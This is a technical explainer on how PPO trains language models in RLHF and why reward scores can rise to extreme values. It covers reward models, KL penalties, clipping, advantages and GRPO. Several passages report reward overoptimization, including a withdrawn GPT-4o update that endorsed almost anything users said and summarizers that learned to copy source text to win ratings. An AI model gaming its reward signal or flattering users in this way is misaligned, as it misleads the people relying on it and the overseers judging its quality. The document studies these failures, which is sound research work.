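# Proximal Policy Optimization in RLHF: why it can drive reward scores to extreme values, and what clipping and KL penalties do about it

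## Reward models and what an extreme score means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. The first language models trained this way at scale used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. If PPO runs long enough, the score can climb far beyond anything in the second network's training data while the answers stop improving or get worse. Much of the confusion about extreme scores comes from reading the score as a grade.

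### The three stages of RLHF

The usual recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Liu, Shi and Sun still describe it as the typical pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a general-purpose text predictor, to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

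Labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A network called the reward model then learned to give a higher number, the reward score, to the responses they ranked higher. OpenAI's training set for the reward model had 33,000 prompts.

In the last stage, the fine-tuned model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO updates the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The 31,000 prompts used in this stage have no human labels, so the language model learns about human preferences only through the single score given to each response.

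In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one, and researchers measure how far the policy drifts from it.

### What comparisons can and cannot fix

Researchers collect comparisons, which don't give any answer an absolute score, because people are bad at giving such scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical ratings, so the researchers asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations.

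To get from choices to numbers, the reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the response the labeler chose, y⁻ for the one the labeler rejected, and r for the reward score. Then

P(a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average, over all comparisons, of

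loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The difference between two scores is therefore a log-odds: the natural logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer the first response.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that one can even add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the comparisons alone give no reason to treat a 3 on one prompt as equal to a 3 on another.

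Nothing caps the reward model's output either. A reward model is a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next token, has been replaced by one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues write that number as a weighted sum of the network's internal features (4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B), and this sum can take any value. The squeezing function σ is used only in the reward model's training loss, so PPO receives the raw sum.

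The table below takes two responses to the same prompt and shows how the Bradley–Terry model translates the gap between their scores.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Expected upsets | Loss if the labeler agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 in 8 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 149 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 22,000 | 0.000045 |
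| 20 | 99.9999998% | 1 in 485 million | 0.000000002 |

Increasing the score gap between two responses from 0 to 2 substantially changes the predicted preference, but increasing it from 10 to 20 barely changes it. No one could check the difference between those larger gaps from human labels, either. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. If every pair in a dataset of that size had a true gap of 10, about three labels would favor the lower-scoring response; with a true gap of 20, the expected number is practically zero. A difference of three labels is very little evidence, and real labels are much noisier than this. InstructGPT's trained labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

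Within the range of responses that people have compared, labels that contradict the model's predictions limit the gaps between scores, because the loss on a confident wrong prediction grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Outside that range, a score of 20 is the network's extrapolation, and there were no labels to correct it.

PPO weights every point of score equally. Wang and colleagues consider two responses, one that beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already good, a person would see little difference between them. Yet their raw scores differ by 2.3 points, more than the gap between a response that wins 50% of the time and one that wins 88%. Optimizing the raw score perfectly, with a penalty of weight 1 on drift from the reference policy, multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by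 about ten, even though the reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish the two.

### Normalization, and a definition of "extreme"

The data don't determine the zero point, so researchers set it by hand. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs, so that the human-written reference summaries had a mean score of 0. OpenAI likewise shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations had a mean score of 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the initial policy's average score to 0 so that different reward models could be compared.

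Subtracting the mean from reward scores preserves their log-odds interpretation, so a gap of 2 still means an 88% predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the unit, so a gap of 2 now means two standard deviations and corresponds to 88% only if the standard deviation was already 1. Neither operation bounds the scores, and subtracting a single mean doesn't remove offsets that differ between prompts.

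A raw score of 20 may thus be ordinary or absurd. If the reference policy's responses average 18 with a standard deviation of 2, a 20 is slightly good. If they average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, it is more than 13 standard deviations out. The sensible measure of an extreme score is

(score − mean score of the reference policy) / (standard deviation of the reference policy's scores),

that is, how many standard deviations the score lies above what the reference policy produces.

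If those scores followed a normal curve, about one response in 740 would score more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 3.5 million more than 5. Real scores may not follow a normal curve, so these figures are only a guide. Still, a policy whose responses average 10 standard deviations above the mean is producing text that its starting model would essentially never have written. The reward model probably wasn't trained on labels for such text either. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data, for example, came from supervised models, and only some came from models already trained with PPO.

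### KL divergence: how far the policy has moved

The score shows what optimization has gained. A separate quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved to get it. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0.

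Suppose a prompt allows just two answers, yes and no. The reference policy gives each with probability 0.5, and after training the policy answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the reference policy answers yes half the time, a policy that always answers yes has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for favoring yes. If the reference policy answers yes only once in a thousand times, always answering yes gives a divergence of log 1000, or 6.9 nats. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the 90% example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

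The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so it can be much larger than in a yes-or-no example. The PPO policies that Stiennon and colleagues list were 1.8 to 19 nats from their supervised starting points.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward score without training the policy. It draws n responses from a fixed model, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. It is a useful comparison for PPO because one can calculate its KL divergence from the fixed model using only n.

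The calculation is short. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. A random response has a rank spread evenly over that interval. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

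KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.9 nats for n = 1000. Because the distance grows logarithmically with n, Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats even with n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. It is close to the true divergence when every response is so unlikely that the n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is a fair assumption for long free-form answers and a bad one for short ones. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For n = 1000, the divergence is therefore at most 5.9 nats.

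Best-of-n also differs from PPO in that it uses only the ranking of the reward model's scores. As Stiennon and colleagues observe, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the selected response unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the winner scored 4 or 400. The size of the scores does affect PPO. Best-of-n is also limited to responses that the fixed model has generated. If scores followed a normal curve, the best of 1000 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a policy that averages 10 standard deviations above it is well beyond what selecting from 1000 responses would find.

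### Reward score and true reward

The true reward is the quality, as people would judge it, that the reward score is meant to measure. No one observes it directly during training, and even the human labels capture it imperfectly. For example, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models that learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labelers rated the results very highly, possibly because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model approximates these labels, which adds further error.

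Overoptimization means continuing to raise the reward score after the true reward has stopped improving or started to fall.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, and Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so a held-out test set exposes the problem. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that an overoptimized policy gets better at earning reward on new prompts too. Scoring its responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the failure, because the fault lies in the reward model's measurement.

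Lambert's main example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that shipped on April 25, 2025 and made the model endorse almost anything a user said. The update's training had included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update three days after release.

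## How PPO trains a language model, step by step

The reward model gives a finished response a single score, but a language model generates the response one token at a time. PPO turns that score into a separate adjustment for every token, making some more likely and others less. A training run consists of hundreds or thousands of rounds, each with the same steps.

In reinforcement learning terms, the state at step t, written s_t, is the prompt plus every token the policy has produced so far. The action is the next token, y_t. An episode is one complete response of T tokens.

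*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) describes four networks that PPO has to coordinate. The reward model and the reference policy stay frozen. Training updates the policy and a value network, or critic, which predicts how much reward the policy will still collect from a given state.

A round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program stores the probability of every token. The policy as it stands at this moment is the old policy.
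2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The program compares each token's probability with its probability under the reference policy and charges for the difference.
4. The value network predicts the remaining reward at each token. From these predictions and the actual rewards, the program computes each token's advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected.
5. The optimizer makes one or more passes over the batch, adjusting the policy and the value network. The program then discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

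### One score at the end, a charge at every token

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write out the reward for each token. For every token before the last it is

R_t = −β · [log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t)],

and for the last token it is

R_T = −β · [log π(y_T | s_T) − log π_ref(y_T | s_T)] + r(x, y).

Here π is the policy that generated the response, π_ref is the reference policy, β is the KL coefficient and r(x, y) is the reward score. The KL penalty applies at every token, and the reward score is added only at the last one. The bracketed terms for a whole response sum to its log-ratio, and the average log-ratio over responses sampled from π is the KL divergence.

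A single bracket can be negative. If the policy happens to pick a token that is now less likely than it was under the reference policy, the charge becomes a small bonus. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 training code, has an example with a three-token response: a comma, "he" and "would". After one gradient step the three log-ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With a reward score of 0.4 and β = 0.15, the starting value in that code, the token rewards are +0.05, +0.006 and 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305. (The post's own arithmetic drops the minus sign, which would pay the policy for drifting.)

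For a longer answer the charges add up. Take 48 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.5, so that a typical token is about 1.65 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.05, each token costs 0.025 points on average and the whole answer costs

48 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.2 points.

If the final score is 3, the KL penalty of 1.2 reduces the answer's total reward to 1.8. The penalty removes only 40% of the score, even though the total log-ratio of 24 nats exceeds the 19 nats of the furthest-drifted policy that Stiennon and colleagues list. At this β, drifting that far increases the total reward whenever it raises the score by more than 1.2 points.

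Some training setups also use fixed rules to set the score. In their style tasks, which asked for a short continuation of a book excerpt, Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24. Ivison and colleagues give a large negative reward, such as −10, to responses that reach the length limit before finishing.

### Values and advantages

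If the program gave each token credit for all the reward that followed it, the first token in the 48-token example would get 1.8 and the last 2.975. Every token in a high-scoring answer would become more likely, including those that contributed nothing. These errors would average out over enough samples, but the individual updates would be very noisy.

The value network reduces the noise by supplying an expectation. Its output V(s_t) is a prediction of the total reward from state s_t to the end of the response. When the policy adds a token, the prediction changes, and the change shows whether the token helped:

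δ_t = R_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The value after the last token is 0. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF normally uses γ = 1, so a reward at the end counts in full.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from 2015, adds up these changes with decreasing weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + … , up to the last token.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. As an example, a three-token answer receives a final score of 3, with no KL penalty for simplicity. The value network predicts 1.0 before the first token, 1.5 before the second and 2.5 before the third.

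| Token | Prediction V | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

With λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction, for example 3 − 1.0 = 2.0 for the first token. This estimate doesn't depend on the later predictions, but it includes all the randomness from sampling the later tokens. With λ = 0, each token gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction, which is far less noisy but wrong wherever the value network is wrong. A common choice in RLHF is λ = 0.95.

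The subtraction also corrects for the arbitrary zero point of reward scores. If someone adds 5 to every score, the value network learns to predict 5 more and the advantages return to what they were. The same happens if the offset applies to only one prompt, because the value network takes the prompt as input. A score of 8 produces a positive advantage only if the value network predicted less than 8.

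All this relies on the value network being roughly right. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run where it wasn't. The ByteDance team trained a model on competition mathematics that needs long written reasoning, using two standard RLHF settings: λ = 0.95 and a value network that started as a copy of the reward model. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. The reward came from a rule-based answer checker, which is unlikely to favor short answers, so the team looked for the cause in the advantages.

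They found that a reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give incomplete ones lower scores. A value network copied from it therefore predicts more reward as a response goes on, and each rise produces a positive δ. Early tokens have the most δs after them, so they get the largest undeserved advantage. The policy learns to favor early tokens, and its answers get shorter.

The other problem was λ, because the final score's direct contribution shrinks by a factor of λ with each token back from the end. In a 48-token summary with λ = 0.95, about 9% of it reaches the first token. In a 1,000-token response the share is effectively zero, so the training signal for the early tokens depends entirely on what the value network has learned. Yuan and colleagues first trained the value network on responses from a fixed policy. They then used λ = 1 for its training targets and kept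 a smaller λ for the policy. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, the model's score rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0.

Many implementations also whiten the advantages. OpenAI's 2019 code, for example, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation within each minibatch. After whitening, multiplying every reward by 10, including the KL penalty, leaves the policy's update essentially unchanged. Multiplying only the reward model's scores by 10, however, has the same effect as dividing β by 10. The strength of the KL penalty therefore depends on the spread of the reward scores as well as on β, so β = 0.05 can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

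### Why a plain policy gradient is not enough

With advantages in hand, the simplest way to improve the policy is the ordinary policy gradient. It changes the policy's parameters to increase the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

log π(y_t | s_t) · A_t.

This formula makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Its justification covers only one gradient step. After that step the policy has changed, so the batch is no longer a sample of what it would write, and the program should generate a new one. This is slow with language models. Ivison and colleagues found that generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

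Taking several steps on the same batch would save work, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the OpenAI paper that introduced PPO, reports that doing this with the plain formula often leads to destructively large updates. If a token's advantage is positive, raising its probability always increases the formula's value, no matter how far the probability has already risen, even though the advantage was estimated for the old policy.

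An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), solved this by setting a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies at every update. TRPO needs an approximate second-order calculation, and it doesn't work with networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or share parameters between the policy and the value function. Schulman and colleagues wanted PPO to be similarly reliable using ordinary gradient steps.

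### The clipped objective

PPO's objective uses the probability ratio, which compares the current policy with the old one:

ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t).

At the start of a round every ratio is 1. For each token, the objective is

L_t = min( ρ_t·A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_t ),

and the optimizer increases the average of L_t over the batch. The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2.

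The ratio's denominator uses the old policy, which changes every round, while the KL penalty uses the reference policy, which never changes. The two are easy to confuse, and in their appendix Ivison and colleagues write the ratio with the reference policy in the denominator.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy and ε = 0.2, the clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to probabilities of 0.08 and 0.12.

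| Current probability | Ratio | Objective if the advantage is +2 | Objective if the advantage is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 (flat) |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.4 (flat) | −3.0 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.4 (flat) | −4.0 |

With an advantage of +2, the objective rises from 2.0 to 2.4 as the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.12. Above 0.12 the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −2, the objective rises from −2.0 to −1.6 as the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and is flat below 0.08.

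Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided. Suppose the token has an advantage of +2 but its probability has dropped to 0.05, perhaps because of updates meant for other tokens, so the ratio is 0.5. Clipping alone would give 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and leave the token without a gradient. The minimum is the unclipped value, 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which keeps the gradient that pushes the probability back up. In the words of the original paper, the objective is a "pessimistic bound", meaning that it excludes a large change in the ratio if the change would make the result look better and includes it if the result would look worse.

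At the first gradient step of every round, every ratio is 1. Near that value the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one, so the first step is an ordinary policy gradient step and clipping can only matter from the second step on. Ivison and colleagues take a single step per batch in their standard setup, so clipping has no effect there.

Clipping affects few tokens, even with several passes over each batch. Hugging Face measured OpenAI's original code after two epochs of training and found that clipping applied to about 0.5% of tokens, with ratios between 0.74 and 1.23. With PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer, which takes larger early steps at the same settings, clipping applied to 2% of tokens and the largest ratio was 1.8. Ratios can pass the clipping limit because the flat objective there removes the incentive to move them further but doesn't hold them in place.

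The value network trains on the same batch. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and a target computed from the rewards that followed, and many implementations also clip changes in its predictions. The original PPO objective also has an optional entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both note that the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus in RLHF.

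### The evidence for clipping

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because training ended far below the random policy on one task, a running two-legged "half cheetah". The plain log-probability formula did about as badly or worse.

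"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also tested a KL penalty in place of clipping, and the best version scored 0.74. This penalty measured how far each update moved the policy from the old one, with targets of 0.003 to 0.03 nats per action. The KL penalty in RLHF measures total divergence from the fixed starting model. In OpenAI's 2019 code, its target was 6 nats for a 24-token continuation, or 0.25 nats per token. Both are called a "KL penalty" and use the letter β.

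The case for PPO in language models was therefore mostly an inference from other domains. The networks in the robotics test had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the reward in such tasks accumulates over the whole episode instead of arriving at the end. The reason for PPO's design still applies to language models, because sampling takes a lot of compute and it helps to get several safe updates out of each batch. But later experience with reusing batches in language models is mixed, and Ivison and colleagues found that more than one pass per batch destabilized their training.

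### The OpenAI recipes

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for PPO on language models. The table puts them next to the later setup of Ivison and colleagues.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million | about 60,000 |
| Responses per batch | 1,024 (style), 512 (summaries) | 512 (smaller model), 256 (larger) | 64 |
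| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| β | constant, or adjusted to hold a target KL | 0.05 | 0.05 or 0.0325 |
| Value function | shares the policy's network | separate network, starts as the reward model | separate network, starts as the reward model |

Ziegler and colleagues trained each summarization model on 2 million episodes in batches of 512, which makes about 3,900 rounds. Each round had four passes over the whole batch, with one gradient step per pass, so a run had roughly 15,600 steps.

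They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary. The controller first computes how far the measured KL is from its target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target , −0.2 , 0.2 ).

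It then sets

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e).

If the target KL divergence is 6 nats and the policy's is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps this at 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the policy's KL divergence is 5.4 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because β can change by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes 35 updates in a row, and the policy can drift faster than β adjusts. When Hugging Face trained GPT-2 XL with PyTorch's Adam, the KL divergence in one run spiked to 17.5 nats against a target of 6. According to Ivison and colleagues, most later implementations use a fixed β instead.

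Ziegler and colleagues also worried that the reward model would become unreliable as the policy's outputs moved away from the text the reward model was trained on. In some runs, they kept collecting human labels on the policy's new outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times. This made no clear difference on the style tasks. On Reddit summarization, labelers preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one whose reward model had been trained only on the original model's outputs.

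Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function. In a shared network, the value function's early updates, when its predictions are still poor, can damage the language ability the policy gained in pretraining. When they compared the two designs directly, separate networks reached clearly higher reward. The separate value network requires more memory, since it was the same size as the policy and the reward model. They initialized it as a copy of the reward model, which Yuan and colleagues later found harmful for long reasoning. But their summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so the error had far fewer tokens over which to build up.

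### Where PPO stands now

Researchers remove the value network more often than any other part of PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value network with a baseline estimated from several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

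The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) still uses PPO's ratio against the old policy, with the same clip and the same minimum. It also keeps the KL penalty from the reference policy, but applies it in the objective itself instead of in the token rewards. *OR Else* (2026) makes the general point that how to estimate advantages and which loss to use them in are separate choices, so one can change either without changing the other.

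GRPO doesn't need to train or store a second large network as a critic, so it avoids the problems a badly initialized critic can cause. But it needs several responses per prompt, and it doesn't identify which tokens in a response helped. The policy learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same score.

Nearly all reinforcement learning for language models still uses PPO's clipped ratio, but the complete 2017 algorithm, including its value network (the critic), is less common. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls PPO, with its ratio clipping, the dominant recipe and describes GRPO as building on it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) calls PPO and its variants the most widely used algorithms. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that the usual recipe has converged on replacing PPO's value network with a baseline from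 several samples.

Recent model reports include both kinds. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a variation of GRPO. It also replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer to every training prompt, partly to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, uses PPO with a separate critic. The policy and critic have 122 billion parameters each and take turns on the same hardware. *T1* keeps ε = 0.2, sets γ and λ to 1, and trains the critic for one epoch before the policy's first update.

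Others are also returning to the critic, or value network. *Bringing Value Models Back* found that methods with a value network needed fewer samples than methods without one. According to *Start Classifying* (2026), reasoning systems that use PPO often add value-network pretraining, several responses per prompt and asymmetric clipping, which sets the upper and lower limits at different distances from 1.

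Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from human comparisons, but it trains the policy on them directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, using the same data for both. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher across 11 benchmarks, a modest advantage for a method that needs much more compute. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness.

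*Unlocking the Critic* freezes a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics and continues training the policy with the critic's calibrated predictions as the only reward. When the predictions were used as a continuous reward, performance rose above that of ordinary PPO and then fell back. The method matched ordinary PPO on responses of up to 5,120 tokens when the predictions were converted to pass or fail.

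## Why the reward score keeps rising

Advantages, clipping and the value network all serve one objective, a higher average reward. With the KL penalty switched off (β = 0), the reward is simply the reward score. For a single prompt x, its average is

J = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y|x) · r(x, y).

The weights π(y|x) add up to 1, so J is highest when all the weight is on the best-scoring response, however small its lead. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with scores of 3.0 and 3.1, and the policy gives the higher-scoring one with probability p. The average score is 3.0 + 0.1p, which keeps rising until p = 1.

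Expected reward is highest when the model gives the highest-scoring response a probability of 1, which a language model can approach but never reach. The model computes a number called a logit for every possible token, and the softmax function makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. No finite logits give a probability of exactly 1, so the optimum lies at infinite log-odds. Training can move toward it forever, even if the best response has 3.1 points, another has 3.0, and the reward model predicts that only 52.5% of people would prefer the best one.

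### An idealized training run

The speed of this movement depends on the optimizer. The simplest case to analyze is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. (TRPO, PPO's predecessor, approximates it.) *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the update in closed form:

new π(y) ∝ old π(y) · exp(η · A(y)).

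Here η is the step size, A(y) is the response's score minus the policy's current average, and ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Subtracting the same average from every score changes all the terms by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so r(y) can take the place of A(y). If the scores stay fixed, t steps from the reference policy give

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(ηt · r(y)).

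Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives the same formula for training in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. The formula is exact for the natural gradient, and GRPO stayed extremely close to a tilt in Liu's numerical checks.

In a tilt, the log-odds between two responses grow at every step by η times the gap between their scores. With η = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, they grow by 0.01 per step, or by 10 over 1,000 steps. Two responses that started out equally likely then have odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 produces the same odds in 100 steps, so with a smaller gap the policy still reaches near-certainty but takes more steps.

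Real prompts have far more than two possible responses. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that curve by exp(ηt · r) gives another normal curve with the same standard deviation, whose mean is higher by

gain in mean score = ηtσ².

The KL divergence between two normal curves of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so

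KL = (ηtσ)² / 2.

Combining the two formulas gives a gain of σ · √(2·KL). The table uses ησ = 0.01.

| Steps | Gain in mean score (standard deviations) | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

In any tilt, the mean score rises at a rate of η times the variance of the scores under the current policy. In the Gaussian case that variance stays constant, so the mean score rises by the same amount at every step.

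This idealization assumes exact averages over all possible responses and lets the optimizer adjust each response's probability independently, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. It also assumes there is no best response. In reality, a prompt has a finite number of responses up to a given length, and the variance falls to zero as the policy settles on the best one. For long responses, this can require a large KL divergence from the reference policy. If each token of a 48-token response has a probability of about 1 in 7 under the reference policy, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of about 96 nats.

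The formulas match the general shape of real runs. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the reward score eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. This match is only weak evidence for the mechanism. KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so any steady movement in one direction would make it grow quadratically.

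Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that σ · √(2·KL) is also an upper limit on the gain in reward score. The limit applies to any policy at a given KL divergence, whichever algorithm produced it, as long as high scores under the reference policy are no more common than a normal curve allows. The Gaussian tilt reaches this limit exactly. However, the limit keeps rising with KL, and a heavier-tailed distribution of scores makes even larger gains possible.

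### The baseline moves with the policy

The push toward higher scores doesn't weaken once the scores are high, because PPO measures advantages against the value network's prediction, which rises with the policy's scores. Early in training, three responses to a prompt might score 1, 2 and 3 against a prediction of 2, for advantages of −1, 0 and 1. Later, three responses might score 11, 12 and 13 against a prediction of 12. The advantages are again −1, 0 and 1, even if no response in the reward model's training data scored as high as 12. GRPO's group average has the same effect. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, GRPO rewards a response for being better than the others to the same prompt and not merely for a high absolute score.

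The gradient does shrink when the scores of a prompt's responses move closer together. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of its responses' rewards approaches zero. This also holds for PPO, even when much better responses exist.

Rescaling the advantages can cancel this effect. If the three responses score 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1, the raw advantages are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Dividing by their standard deviation of 0.082 gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same values that scores of 11, 12 and 13 would give. GRPO does this separately for each prompt, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 1 point, even though the smaller lead may be entirely error when the reward model is learned.

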